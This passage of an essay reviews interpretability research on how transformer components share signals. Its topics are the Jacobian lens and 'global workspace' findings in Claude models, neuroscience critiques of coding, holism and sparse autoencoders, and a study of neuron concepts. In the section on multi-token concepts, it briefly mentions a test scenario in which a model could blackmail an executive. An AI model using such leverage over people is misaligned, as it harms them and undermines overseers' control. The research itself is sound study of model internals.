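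They applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. In the attention layer they examined most closely, the pieces of the query and key weights usually spanned several heads. One query piece and one key piece together made several heads attend to the previous token. When they removed the query piece, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in all the heads that normally attended to them.

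Bushnaq and colleagues then asked whether these heads also copy the same information. They compared the directions each pair of heads reads values from, and the directions each pair writes to, giving more weight to directions along which the model's activations vary. The read directions overlapped about as much as random ones would, or slightly less, and the write directions about as much or slightly more. They describe these effects as very weak, and conclude tentatively that the heads mostly move different information. They compared heads in the same layer, so the result doesn't show how well any head matches the later components that read its output.

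The heads in this model thus appear to share a rule for where to attend but copy different information from there. If that is common, a channel between two heads may be part of a larger connection among several heads, and scoring heads one pair at a time would count that connection as several separate channels.

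## The view that only a small part is broadcast

A network could have both common features and separate channels. Its components might pass most information along routes that few other components use, and broadcast the rest to many components that use it in different ways. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) argue in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that Anthropic's Claude models work like this. They borrow the idea from global workspace theory in neuroscience, which holds that the brain's specialised processors work largely in isolation, and that information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace that many of them can read. They take no position on whether language models have subjective experience.

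### One direction for each token

Gurnee and colleagues looked for the broadcast part with a method called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It finds the directions in the stream that make a model more likely to output a particular word, immediately or later.

Take the stream vector $h_\ell$ at one position after layer $\ell$ and add a very small vector $\delta$. Every later layer receives a slightly different input, so the final stream vector changes too, both at that position and at later ones. If $\delta$ is small enough, the change is approximately linear:

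$$\Delta h_{\text{final}} \approx \frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}\,\delta$$

The matrix in this equation is the Jacobian. It differs from text to text, because a later component's response depends on what else is in the stream, as Hewitt's objection emphasised. Gurnee and colleagues therefore average it over a thousand passages of 128 tokens, over every position $t$ where $\delta$ could be added, and over every position $t'$ from there onwards:

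$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Apart from normalisation, the unembedding scores a token $w$ by taking the dot product of the final vector with a stored vector $u_w$. The average effect of $\delta$ on that score is therefore

$$u_w\cdot(J_\ell\,\delta) = (J_\ell^{\top}u_w)\cdot\delta, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad v_w = J_\ell^{\top}u_w$$

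Each token $w$ has a J-lens vector $v_w$ at every layer $\ell$. To read an activation, an investigator multiplies it by $J_\ell$, applies the usual normalisation and unembedding, and lists the tokens with the highest scores. The logit lens, an older method, omits $J_\ell$. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model used in most of the experiments, the researchers measured the effect on the second-to-last layer because including the last one sometimes made the lists noisier.

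The averaging separates a signal's general effect on what a model says from its effect in one text. Suppose that, across 100 contexts, a push along some direction raises the score of "spider" by 0.5 in 40 of them and the score of "8" by 1 in only one, where the text asks about legs. The average effects are 0.2 on "spider" and 0.01 on "8", so the lens associates the direction with "spider".

Averaging also limits what the lens can find. If a signal raises a token's score in half of all contexts and lowers it equally in the other half, the average is zero and the lens won't detect it. Gated neurons might produce such signals, because their contributions can reverse sign. The lens can find a direction only if its effect on a token is fairly consistent, so the method partly guarantees the consistency that a shared code requires.

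### Sparse combinations and swaps

The vocabulary has more tokens than the stream has dimensions, and in the middle layers the J-lens vectors span most or all of the stream. Almost any activation can therefore be written as a weighted sum of enough of them. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space more narrowly, as the set of activations that are weighted sums of a few J-lens vectors, usually 25 at most, with no negative weights. An activation's J-space component is the nearest point in this set, which they approximate with a greedy search. The remainder is the activation minus this component.

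To replace one concept with another, they use a coordinate swap. They put the J-lens vectors for the source and target tokens side by side in a matrix $V = [v_s\; v_t]$, use its pseudoinverse $V^{+}$ to find how much of each vector the activation contains, and exchange the two amounts:

$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad h' = h + \alpha\,V\,(\text{swap}(c) - c)$$

The strength $\alpha$ is normally 1. Suppose the source vector is $(1,\,0,\,0)$, the target vector is $(0.6,\,0.8,\,0)$ and the activation is $(2.3,\,0.4,\,5)$. The activation contains 2 times the source vector and 0.5 times the target vector, because $2 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 2.3$ and $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$. Swapping these two amounts gives $(1.7,\,1.6,\,5)$. The third number stays the same because it is zero in both vectors.

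At double strength, the result is $(1.1,\,2.8,\,5)$, which contains 3.5 units of the target, more than the activation originally had of the source, and minus 1 unit of the source. This is no longer an exchange, so successes at double strength are weaker evidence about ordinary runs.

### France, China and sixteen questions

If a signal is broadcast, the same change to it should have the right effect on many different computations. Gurnee and colleagues wrote prompts that require different facts about one country, such as "the capital of France is" and "most people in France speak". For each prompt, they made the same swap, replacing the model's representation of France with that of China at every position across a band of middle layers. The model answered with China's capital, language or continent, depending on the prompt.

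They repeated this with countries, months, animals and number words. Each category had four arguments and four questions, so there were twelve ordered pairs of arguments per question and 192 trials. The answer that fitted the new argument became the model's top output in 76 trials (40%), and in 101 (53%) at double strength.

The swap's success depended heavily on the category. It worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries, in none with number words, and in 34 of 96 with months and animals combined, where most of the successes were with months. Because only six country trials failed, the swap must have worked for at least half of the pairs in each of the four country questions. In most of the failed trials, the model still gave the answer for the original argument and ranked the new answer lower.

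Gurnee and colleagues found that a swap was more likely to fail if the stream was poorly aligned with the original argument's J-lens vector beforehand. For the number words, this suggests that the model may work with small numbers outside the J-space, or may represent them along directions that don't match the J-lens vectors for the number tokens. In either case, the model didn't use the J-lens vector for a number word to answer these questions.

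But numbers that the model has calculated itself can behave differently. Sonnet 4.5 computes (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 by way of 21 and 42. When the researchers replaced 42 with 63, the answer 70 (63 + 7) became much more likely. When they replaced 21 with 63, the answer 133 (63 × 2 + 7) did. The same number fed into different later steps depending on which intermediate result it replaced. Replacing the 4 or the 17 had almost no effect, so the first addition seems to happen outside the J-space.

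Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a public summary of the research, argues that the country answers must all come from one shared representation, because if capitals, languages and so on had separate copies, a single swap could have changed only one answer. This inference is too quick, because a few components could read the France direction in the middle layers and then write separate signals for the mechanisms that produce capitals, languages and currencies. Editing the original signal would then still change every answer. The experiment shows that one signal can supply many computations, but finding out how many components respond to it directly requires measuring them individually.

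### A small component and a large remainder

The country experiment also leaves open whether the J-space is special, since other directions might carry the same concept equally well. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with two-step questions. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to work out that the animal is a spider, though "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing "spider" with "ant" inside the model changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, swaps produced the intended answer 54% of the time on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

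Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect about 17% of the model's depth earlier than swaps of the answer, so the network seems to use the concept before it has computed the answer. One possible objection is that the "spider" vector already contains some "8". If it did, swapping "spider" for "ant" should work at the same depth as swapping "8" for "6" directly.

They then obtained a vector for each intermediate concept without the J-lens, by averaging activations over prompts that imply the same concept through different clues and subtracting the average over all the concepts. They split each vector into its J-space component, which typically held only 10 to 15% of its variance, and the remainder. Over 90 prompts, they got these results:

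| What the researchers swapped | Answers that followed the swap |
|---|---|
| The tokens' J-lens vectors | 60% |
| The J-space component | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the concept's J-space coordinates held at their original values | 6% |

Later layers could compute the new concept from the swapped remainder and write it into the J-space. The experiment in the last row blocks this route, and most of the remainder's effect disappears.

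The definition of the lens doesn't guarantee this result. The lens picks the direction for "China" because that direction makes the model say "China", whereas a successful swap here makes the model say something else, such as "Beijing". The researchers also asked the model to think of an item from some category and then name it, and scaled every swap to the same size. The new item reached the top five outputs in 88% of trials with the J-lens vectors, 59% with the J-space component, and 5% with the remainder. This result is less surprising because a successful swap makes the model say the new item itself, and the lens picks directions for that effect.

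The 6% was measured with the J-space coordinates held at their original values. This blocks the new concept, but it also keeps the old one in place at every later layer. The swapped remainder then has to compete with a signal for the original concept, so the test doesn't show what the remainder could do without that signal. Without the block, the swapped remainder changed more than a quarter of the answers.

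### Writing Spanish and naming Spanish

If only part of the stream is broadcast, the network should be able to do some things without that part. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 short passages whose language was obvious but never stated, and replaced the J-lens vector for that language with the vector for another language throughout the question. When they replaced Spanish with French, the model identified the language of a Spanish passage as French. Asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, and its word for "hello" changed from "Hola" to "Bonjour". But it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage, and still detected a French sentence inserted into the Spanish. The results were similar across eight passages.

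"Spanish" was among the top J-lens tokens about equally often in all four tasks, so a reader could not tell from those lists alone which tasks depended on it. In the J-space too, then, a concept can be present without being used for the task.

However, the swap covered only the tokens of the question, so attention heads could still get the language from the unchanged passage. This may be why the continuation stayed in Spanish. A related experiment avoids this problem by changing every position. Models track the number of characters in a line so that they can break lines at a regular width. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text, no numbers appeared at the top of the J-lens lists, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't move the line break. When the researchers asked how long the line was, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they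 asked for the first letter of the number, the swap changed the answer from F to S. Eleven passages gave similar results.

The model seems to represent a line's length in one form for breaking lines and convert it to another when a question requires it. This fits the view that components share a small vocabulary and also use signals for particular purposes. It is hard to reconcile with the view that each property has one direction that every component uses.

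Another experiment separates the two forms more directly. The researchers showed the model JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was Python. They measured the J-lens activation for "python" and the reading of a probe trained to detect real Python code, with the probe's J-space component removed. Across four such properties, the instruction typically raised the J-lens activation by several standard deviations but moved the probe's reading by no more than about one. Text that had the property moved the probe's reading by three to six standard deviations.

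Gurnee and colleagues also removed the J-space more broadly. At each position, they deleted the stream's components along the ten most active J-lens vectors, except those for tokens the model was about to output. The most extensive version reduced accuracy on two-step questions from near perfect to almost zero. It had little effect on answering multiple-choice knowledge questions, classifying sentiment or finding answers in a passage. But performance on translation, summarising, sonnet writing and TriviaQA, a trivia benchmark, fell well below that of the intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

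Gurnee and colleagues describe the division as one between flexible and automatic processing, and Anthropic lists recalling simple facts among the tasks that don't involve the J-space. The trivia result doesn't fit this description neatly. A better description may be that models can select or recognise an answer without the J-space but often need it to produce one. The researchers admit that they can't predict which tasks will depend on it.

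### The middle layers

The J-space carries different kinds of content at different depths in the model. Gurnee and colleagues number the layers by depth, from 0 to 100, and distinguish three bands. In the early band, up to about layer 38, J-lens lists are mostly noise. In the middle band, which they also call the workspace band, the lists contain abstract concepts that often stay the same over several tokens. This band extends to about layer 92. In the last few layers, the motor band, the lists mostly show the next word. The geometry of the J-lens vectors also changes at roughly these boundaries.

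These measurements all rely on the lens, which might fail in early layers because they are far from the output. To check the first boundary without the lens, the researchers mixed the embeddings of two countries in varying proportions, in sentences like "My sister has always wanted to visit". In early layers, the activation changed gradually with the mixture. From around layer 38, it stayed close to the activation for one country or the other and switched sharply between them.

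In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) had asked for a test of this kind. The two neuroscientists helped develop a neural version of the theory, in which information enters the workspace through a sudden, all-or-nothing change called ignition. In their first draft, they objected that the Claude research had not shown ignition, and they acknowledge the new experiment in the final version. But the experiment doesn't distinguish the J-space from the rest of the activation, which makes the same switch slightly later and less sharply.

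A median of about 25 J-lens vectors are active at a given position in the middle band. After subtracting what the same number of random directions would explain, they account for less than 10% of the variance in the stream. Similarly, at most about 15% of sparse-autoencoder features align with a small set of J-lens vectors and do more than promote the next word. Many of the other features track details such as the first digit of a page range in a citation.

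However, 25 active vectors carry fewer than 25 separate messages. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model long lists of unrelated words and looked for those words among the top 25 J-lens tokens. At any point, they found about six of the words already read across all layers in the band, but only one or two at any single layer. When all the words belonged to one category, nearly the whole category appeared after the first few items, including words the model had not yet read. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that the contents are best understood as a single context, with many tokens describing aspects of it.

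This makes the tokens imprecise labels. After the single word "shark", the list contained "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". An active "whale" vector therefore doesn't mean that the text has mentioned a whale, and it may indicate only sea creatures in general. The lens assigns exactly one token to each direction, but the components that read the direction may not use it with exactly that token's meaning.

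The same token can also have different roles at different depths. The researchers used sentences that imply a concept without naming it, such as one that mentions croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower. They asked the model to name either the implied country or any other country. Removing the "France" vector from late middle layers made the model less likely to say "France" in both cases. Removing it from early middle layers barely affected the model's ability to name the implied country, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when asked for a different one. So the early vector seems to record that the sentence implies France, while the late one is closer to an instruction to say "France". The lens computes a separate "France" vector for each layer, and these vectors shouldn't be treated as one item of vocabulary just because they share a label.

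### How many components respond

The evidence so far comes mostly from the model's outputs. To find out whether many components respond to J-lens vectors, Gurnee and colleagues examined the model's weights. They fed unit vectors, one at a time, into the next MLP layer and divided the length of its output by the length of the output for a typical random direction. They call this ratio the gain. The gain for J-lens vectors was close to 1 in early layers and rose to about 10 in the middle band, while the gain for the directions that neurons write to stayed near 1 throughout.

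They also matched each neuron's read direction to the most similar direction in a pool made up half of J-lens vectors and half of directions taken from neurons' weights. By chance, 50% of neurons would match a J-lens vector best. About 15% did in early layers, and 60 to 65% did in the middle band. This test measures breadth more directly than gain does, and it shows only a modest preference for J-lens vectors in the middle band. Anthropic reports a factor of about a hundred in parts of the network, but that factor is for connections to components, so it can't be compared directly with the tenfold gain.

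Attention heads can carry J-space content from one position to others. The researchers searched for heads that strongly amplify J-lens vectors and keep different vectors distinct when copying them, then removed the top 1%. At the most affected layers, 67% of the top 25 J-lens tokens stayed in the top 25, compared with 86% after removing random heads from the same layers. The model's next-word prediction changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads.

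In another test, the researchers added a J-lens vector while the model read a prompt, then asked the model what they had added. The same ablation reduced the rate of correct reports from 54% to 9%, while removing random heads didn't reduce it. These heads therefore matter for transmitting J-space content to later positions, although the test doesn't measure how many components use it there.

### How much follows from the definition

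A sceptic could object that the lens looks for directions with large effects on later layers, so it is no surprise that later layers amplify them. This is partly correct, and some algebra shows why. A matrix stretches some directions more than others, by factors called its singular values, $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_d$. A J-lens vector is an unembedding vector multiplied by $J_\ell^{\top}$, which tilts it towards the directions that $J_\ell$ stretches most. If the unembedding vectors pointed in random directions, the average squared stretch of J-lens vectors, relative to that of random directions, would be

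$$R = \frac{d\,\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\big(\sum_i \sigma_i^2\big)^2}$$

where each J-lens vector counts in proportion to its squared length. $R$ is never below 1, and equals 1 only if $J_\ell$ stretches every direction equally. With two dimensions and stretches of 3 and 1, it is $2 \times 82/100 = 1.64$, so J-lens vectors are stretched about 1.28 times as much as random ones. If $J_\ell$ stretched 1% of all directions equally and eliminated the rest, $R$ would be 100, which is a tenfold advantage without any vocabulary.

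The formula concerns the combined effect of all later layers, while the measured gain is for the next MLP layer alone, so we can't use the formula to work out how much of the tenfold gain follows from the definition. But the pattern across layers suggests that the definition doesn't explain all of it. The lens is defined the same way at every depth, and the formula implies the greatest advantage where the lens's vectors occupy only a small part of the stream, as they do in early layers. Yet the gain is close to 1 in those layers and rises in the middle band, where the vectors spread over most of the stream.

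In the search for attention heads, Gurnee and colleagues also tried the J-lens vectors after a random rotation, which changes the vectors' directions but preserves the angles between them. No heads relayed the rotated set nearly as well, so the result doesn't arise merely because J-lens vectors are clustered together. But the rotation also destroys their alignment with later weights, which the definition selects for, so this control can't rule out the sceptic's explanation. The MLP test had no rotated control.

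Dictionary features are a better control because a sparse autoencoder learns them from activations alone. The researchers grouped the features by the kurtosis of their J-lens scores, which measures how concentrated the scores are on a few tokens, regardless of the scores' overall size. The features with the most concentrated scores had the highest gain, and in early middle layers their gain exceeded that of the J-lens vectors. Features can therefore have unusually strong effects on the next MLP layer even when they weren't chosen for the size of their effect.

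A further control would multiply random combinations of unembedding vectors by $J_\ell^{\top}$. The resulting directions would have the same bias towards influential parts of the stream, but no connection to any particular word. If their gain were also about ten, the J-lens vectors would be influential, but not because they correspond to words. The MLP test used only random directions, neuron directions and dictionary features as controls, so it does not rule this out.

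Neurons' read directions align best with the J-space early in the middle band, while their write directions align best with it towards the end. This order also doesn't quite fit a broadcast from many components to many others, in which much of the writing should come before the reading. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the late writing prepares the output. They haven't worked out how content enters the J-space, so the evidence for many readers is considerably stronger than the evidence for many writers.

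### Concepts longer than one token

The J-lens has vectors only for concepts that the tokeniser stores as a single token. In one test scenario the model could blackmail an executive, but "blackmail" is more than one token, so the lens showed only "black" and other fragments. The lens also can't show how concepts relate to each other. If "spider", "legs" and "eight" are all active, it lists them without showing that the spider has eight legs.

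Gurnee and colleagues tried to extend the vocabulary with a template lens. For each of about 12,700 common words, Claude wrote passages that the word would naturally continue. The researchers averaged the activations at the end of each word's passages, then adjusted for the average and spread of activations across all the words. This gives a direction that distinguishes texts where the word comes next from other texts. Swapping the template for "Tchaikovsky" with the one for "Beethoven" changed the model's answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. Swapping the first tokens of the names did not. J-lens swaps succeeded less often for longer words, while template swaps worked about equally well at every length.

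The network therefore uses some signals that have no J-lens vector, and the vocabulary the lens finds is partly a product of the tokeniser. The template lens selects directions by their correlation with the next word, so, like other correlational methods, it sometimes shows the final answer in early layers and misses the intermediate steps.

### Comments and replications

Dehaene and Naccache call the J-space findings a landmark in consciousness research, but they also describe how the J-space differs from the workspace they proposed for the brain. They expect the brain to have dedicated workspace neurons with long-range connections, whereas J-lens vectors run through the same units that carry everything else. The brain also sustains its workspace through loops, which a transformer lacks within a single pass. They suggest that successive layers, and the tokens the model writes and then rereads,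 may partly make up for the missing loops.

They also proposed a test of whether the J-space helps connect distant pieces of information. In the version for Claude, the first word of a sequence determines the last, with a varying number of irrelevant words between them. In preliminary results, removing the J-space impaired completion when the gap was long, but not when the two words were adjacent. This would support the idea that the J-space carries information across positions, but it would not show how many components read it.

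The main experiments use Claude models, whose weights aren't public. Gurnee and colleagues released code for the method, and Neuronpedia hosts a version for open models. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) includes Neel Nanda's independent replication of some of the findings on an open-weight model. Nanda leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether small models have an equally rich J-space or when in training it appears, but they found one in a model trained only to predict text.

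## The view that activations have no fixed meaning of their own

The views described so far differ on how many components respond to a signal, but they share the assumption that a vector in the residual stream can stand for something, such as a country or a position in a list. Sceptics question that assumption with arguments from neuroscience and the philosophy of language. A recent study of a small transformer also found that most of what a typical neuron responds to doesn't fit an obvious concept.

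### Codes in the brain

Neuroscientists often say that a neuron's firing encodes something, such as the angle of a line on a screen. Brette (2018) argues in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?* that this conflates three claims: that the firing corresponds to a property of the stimulus, that it represents that property for the brain, and that it helps cause what the brain does next. Recording a neuron while varying the stimulus supports only the first claim.

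Suppose a light-sensitive cone in the eye absorbs 80% of green light and 40% of red light. An experimenter who always uses 100 units of light gets a response of 80 for green and 40 for red, and so can identify the colour from the response. But 200 units of red light also produce a response of 80. The experimenter can infer the colour only because the brightness is constant, and the rest of the brain can't tell from the cone's response whether that is true. An animal with only this type of cone is therefore colour-blind, even though the experimenter can identify the colour from the cone's response.

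Brette also objects that a code is informative only to someone who already knows what its items refer to. The experimenter knows which stimulus produced which response, but the brain has only its own signals and actions, and has to learn how they relate to one another. Brette argues that codes are unsuited to this because they lack the structure to represent relations. He further objects that the coding metaphor misdescribes how neurons affect one another. Experimenters describe neurons with quantities such as the number of spikes in a trial, whereas neurons interact through individual spikes at particular times, in circuits full of loops. He concludes that the metaphor can't be a valid basis for theories of brain function.

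The journal published 27 commentaries on the article. In one of them, *Is coding a relevant metaphor for building AI?*, Santoro, Hill and colleagues (2019) argue that the metaphor is an insufficient guide for building an AI that learns to achieve short- and long-term goals in a complex, changing environment. This is milder than Brette's conclusion, because an insufficient guide can still be useful. It also concerns how to build a system, so it leaves open what researchers will find inside one after training. In his response to the commentaries, *Neural coding*, Brette (2019) calls the picture behind the metaphor a bureaucratic model of the brain.

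A defender of neural codes can give a good answer to the cone example by looking at several cones together. If a second type of cone absorbs 40% of green light and 80% of red, then 100 units of green produce responses of 80 and 40, while 200 units of red produce 80 and 160. The first cone responds identically to both lights, but the ratio between the two cones' responses distinguishes green from red at any brightness. So whatever reads the group may still be able to recover a property that no single cell encodes.

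Lewis's signalling games partly answer the objection about reference. The receiver in those games never sees the state of the world and doesn't need a list of what the signals refer to. It only needs to respond to each signal in a way that suits the state, which it can learn by trial and error. Brette could reply that this works for two states and two acts, but that perception requires much more structure.

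### From the brain to a transformer

Brette's warning about correspondence applies fully to transformers. Someone who looks for a "French" direction using pairs of sentences that differ only in language has held everything else constant, like the experimenter with the lamp. In ordinary text, the activation along that direction may also vary with the topic or the writer's style, and a component that reads this direction receives the sum of these effects.

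In a transformer, unlike in most of the brain, researchers can check what information in a vector is available to later components. They have all the weights, so they can compute exactly how much of the vector each later component receives, and they can change the vector and run the model again. When researchers replaced Claude 3.5 Haiku's "antonym" features with "synonym" features found on an English prompt, the model answered a French request for an antonym with a French synonym. This is evidence that the features help cause the model's answer as well as correspond to the concepts. Researchers can't run a comparable experiment on most of the brain, because they can record or stimulate only a small part of its neurons.

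The objection about causes is weaker for transformers. A transformer has no loops within a single pass, and its stream vector at a given layer and position is a list of numbers that later components multiply by their weights. But interpretability researchers also use averages. The J-lens averages a signal's effects over a thousand passages, and no component receives that average. A label from the lens therefore describes what a vector usually does, and can be wrong for a particular text.

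The objection about reference applies in part to transformers. The embedding and unembedding assign a vector to every token, so a transformer's signals have a fixed starting point and end point, which the brain's signals lack. In the middle layers, an investigator still has to infer what a signal stands for from how components produce it and respond to it.

Brette argues that a correspondence does not establish fixedness or use, two of the four criteria. He is right, so further tests are needed, and some signals in language models have passed them. His argument has little bearing on sharing.

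### Holism and the word "growing"

Holism about meaning is the thesis that words mean what they do because of their relations to other words or, in its strongest form, to all the other words in the language. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, asks whether holism is true of language models, without claiming that it is therefore true of human language. Grindrod and others had previously argued that it is true of language models, because they place words in a space where words with similar meanings lie close together.

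On this version of holism, a word's meaning depends only on its neighbours, not on its own location. Suppose a model stores "king" as $(1,\,0)$, "queen" as $(0.8,\,0.6)$ and "salt" as $(0,\,1)$, while a second model stores them as $(0,\,1)$, $(-0.6,\,0.8)$ and $(-1,\,0)$. No word has the same vector in both models, but the second set is the first rotated by 90 degrees, so the distances between words are the same. The holist therefore says that the two models represent the same meanings. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that holists cannot compare meanings across two such spaces. Grindrod answers that they can do so by comparing each word's nearest neighbours.

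Dictionary features seem to conflict with this view. Perhaps "king" means what it does because its vector combines features for *masculine*, *royal* and *leader*, and it would mean the same thing whatever vectors "queen" and "prince" had. In "Edith got a toy lion for her birthday", the model might remove *ferocious* and *large* from the vector for "lion" and add *cuddly* and *soft*. Word meanings would then be built from a basic list of features, and a word could have its meaning without being related to most other words.

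A sparse autoencoder rebuilds activations by adding features together, but Grindrod argues by analogy that this does not make the features parts of what the activations mean. If you printed every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten columns, many columns would be identical, so you could rebuild many words from a common stock of strips. The strips would be parts of the printed words, but you could learn nothing from them about what the words mean.

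Features do at least look interpretable, which strips of paper don't, so Grindrod examines some. The main example is the token "growing" in a sentence near the start of *Moby-Dick* that begins "Whenever I find myself growing grim". In a dictionary for a one-layer transformer, only four features were noticeably active on this token:

| What the feature responds to, by its human label | Activation, as a percentage of the feature's maximum |
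|---|---|
| "Grow" and "grown" | 45.44 |
| Words that predict "me", "myself" or "I" | 15.02 |
| Words ending in "-ing" | 12.43 |
| Physical or body-related verbs | 8.29 |

Grindrod chose this case because it is unusually tidy, and all four features fit the text. Even the last one fits, because its strongest examples are verbs that go with parts of the body, as in "his knees flexed", and the narrator is "growing grim about the mouth". But the features don't break the meaning of "growing" into simpler parts. The first is close to a feature for the word itself, so the others add little.

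Fodor had raised a similar problem for definitions. If part of the meaning of "red" is *colour*, then removing *colour* should leave a meaning that distinguishes red from other colours without implying colour, and it's hard to see what that could be. Features add another difficulty because they come in degrees. If "king" contains *royal* at some strength, a vector with half as much *royal* should also mean something.

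Grindrod also took a random sample of features from a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. The sample included features for references to salt, air-conditioning systems, pilot credentials and the "namespace" keyword in computer code. These are too specific to be the basic elements from which other meanings are built. Autoencoders with different numbers of features also divide the same activations differently, which matters more for whether the vocabulary belongs to the model.

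Grindrod concludes that features are meaningful units on a par with words, not parts of word meanings, so the holist can add them to the network of similarities as extra nodes. This works only if the features are countable. Directions are continuous, so there is always a third direction between any two features, and infinitely many nodes would be hard to treat as a network. Grindrod replies that we shouldn't expect a meaningful feature halfway between *salt* and *air-conditioning systems*.

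This reply rests on intuition, and the experimental evidence is mixed. Mixtures of two countries' embeddings switched sharply from one country to the other in Claude's middle layers, as Grindrod would predict. But in GPT-2 small's signals for list positions, the regions for the middle objects lay between those for the first and the last. The stream seems to hold some content as separate items and some along a scale.

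### Neighbours and readers

Even if Grindrod is right about word meanings, components could still share a code, because the items in that code don't have to be parts of word meanings. For example, a later component could use "ends in -ing" to help predict what comes next, even though it is a poor candidate for part of the meaning of "growing".

A larger difference between holism about words and communication inside a network is that a component responds to how a vector lies relative to the component's own weights, not to the vector's neighbours. In the first of the two toy models above, a component that reads along $(1,\,0)$ receives 1 from "king". If you rotate the three word vectors to their positions in the second model but leave this component unchanged, it receives 0, although every word has kept its neighbours. If you rotate the component's read direction as well, it receives 1 again.

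The relations that matter for communication therefore include those between signals and the weights of the components that read them. If we count those relations, the holist is surely right that a vector has no meaning by itself, because the same 768 numbers could do something quite different in another model. This is close to the view that a signal's content depends on its consumer.

Holism does not dispute sharing or use, and it denies determinacy only for a signal considered in isolation. Determinacy requires that facts about the network settle what a signal means, and the weights are such facts, however many of them are involved. A signal's meaning also stays fixed from one text to the next as long as the weights don't change, because the relations it depends on stay the same. But under strict holism, further training would slightly alter every meaning, so a signal would be only roughly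 the same before and after.

### The 72% with no obvious concept

Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, measured how much of a neuron's behaviour fits a concept. The main model, which Oskin trained from scratch, has GPT-2 small's architecture without the bias terms. Oskin first found which tokens drive a neuron by putting each of several hundred common tokens at the same position in a set of texts, averaging the neuron's activation for each token, and keeping the forty with the highest averages.

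Oskin then compared the embeddings of the forty tokens to see which belonged together. A token counted as part of a concept if it resembled the others more than a token in a random set of the same size would. Typically eleven tokens passed this test, and they accounted for 28% of the neuron's response. The other twenty-nine accounted for 72%.

How strongly this supports the sceptic depends heavily on the measure used. Similar embeddings indicate that words can replace one another, as "red" and "blue" can. Embedding similarity is much worse at detecting words that are related in other ways. Oskin gives the example of things that can have a corner, such as a street, a room and a bed. Nothing in training makes the embeddings of these words similar. Embedding similarity also largely misses other real categories, including negated auxiliaries, units of measurement and words that open a sentence.

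Even the 28% might be too high. Some neurons may only move information about a particular token from one layer to the next, and this test can't distinguish them from neurons that respond to what the token means. Oskin therefore treats both percentages as upper limits on the meaningful part.

### Testing for noise and coincidence

A neuron responds to much the same odd collection of leftover tokens in different texts, so these responses don't appear to be noise, which would change with the surrounding text. Oskin split sixteen texts into two groups of eight and averaged each neuron's responses within each group. The two sets of averages agreed at 0.648.

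The next task was to find where these responses come from. For each neuron, Oskin added up the activations of all earlier components on a given token and weighted each by how well its write direction matched the neuron's read direction:

$$s(t) = \sum_{v\ \text{earlier}} \cos\theta_v\; a_v(t)$$

Here $a_v(t)$ is component $v$'s activation on token $t$, and $\theta_v$ is the angle between the two directions, corrected for how the layers in between transform the stream. If earlier components write the signals that drive the neuron, tokens with a high score should drive it strongly.

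A leftover token that really drives a neuron outscored a randomly chosen other token about 58% of the time, slightly above the 50% expected by chance. For tokens that belong to a concept, the success rate was 63%. Shuffling the weights among the components brought the success rate down to chance, as did replacing the earlier components with ones in the neuron's own layer, which can't affect the neuron.

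The components with high scores could be what Oskin calls siblings, which read the same signal as the neuron and so are active at the same times, even if neither affects the other. Oskin tested this by weighting each earlier component by how closely its read direction, instead of its write direction, resembled the neuron's read direction. This predicted the neuron's responses about as well as using write directions did, so the ranking alone couldn't rule out siblings.

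Deleting components could distinguish the two explanations, because removing a sibling shouldn't affect the neuron. Oskin removed 24 random earlier components at a time and compared the change in the neuron's responses with what each weighting predicted. The weighting by write directions tracked the change slightly, with an advantage of 0.059, while the sibling weighting scored 0.0005, practically zero. Earlier components therefore supply some of the drive for the leftover tokens, but the effects are small, and most of the variation remains unexplained.

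Oskin then sorted each neuron's forty tokens by how many layers their drive had travelled. This produced about four groups per neuron, and words of the same part of speech tended to fall in the same group more often than in random partitions. Oskin describes the groups as grammatical categories, such as auxiliaries, degree adverbs and numbers, but the examples are less tidy. One group contains "can", "may", "could" and "should" along with "context", "about" and "they".

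Oskin's explanation is that signals from far back have changed direction on the way, so comparing them with the embeddings no longer works. But in the main model, the predicted link between how far a signal had travelled and whether it lacked a name wasn't clearly different from zero, though it was much clearer in a version with a different activation function.

### Meaning in a layer's own terms

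Other results in the paper suggest that some signals look meaningless because researchers interpret them in the wrong terms. Oskin tried to predict from a neuron's read direction alone which eight tokens drive it most. Comparing this direction with the output vocabulary, as the logit lens does for activations, identified only 7% of them, compared with 1.6% by chance. Comparing it with the average activation that each token produces at the neuron's own layer identified about 59%. Someone using only the first method would conclude that most neurons respond to nothing in particular.

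The prediction got worse as Oskin asked for longer lists, and for half of the 512 candidate tokens it was worse than guessing. This is partly because the neurons' activation function, GELU, dips and then rises for negative inputs, so it doesn't preserve the order of the readings. The weights therefore identify little beyond the few tokens at the top of a neuron's list.

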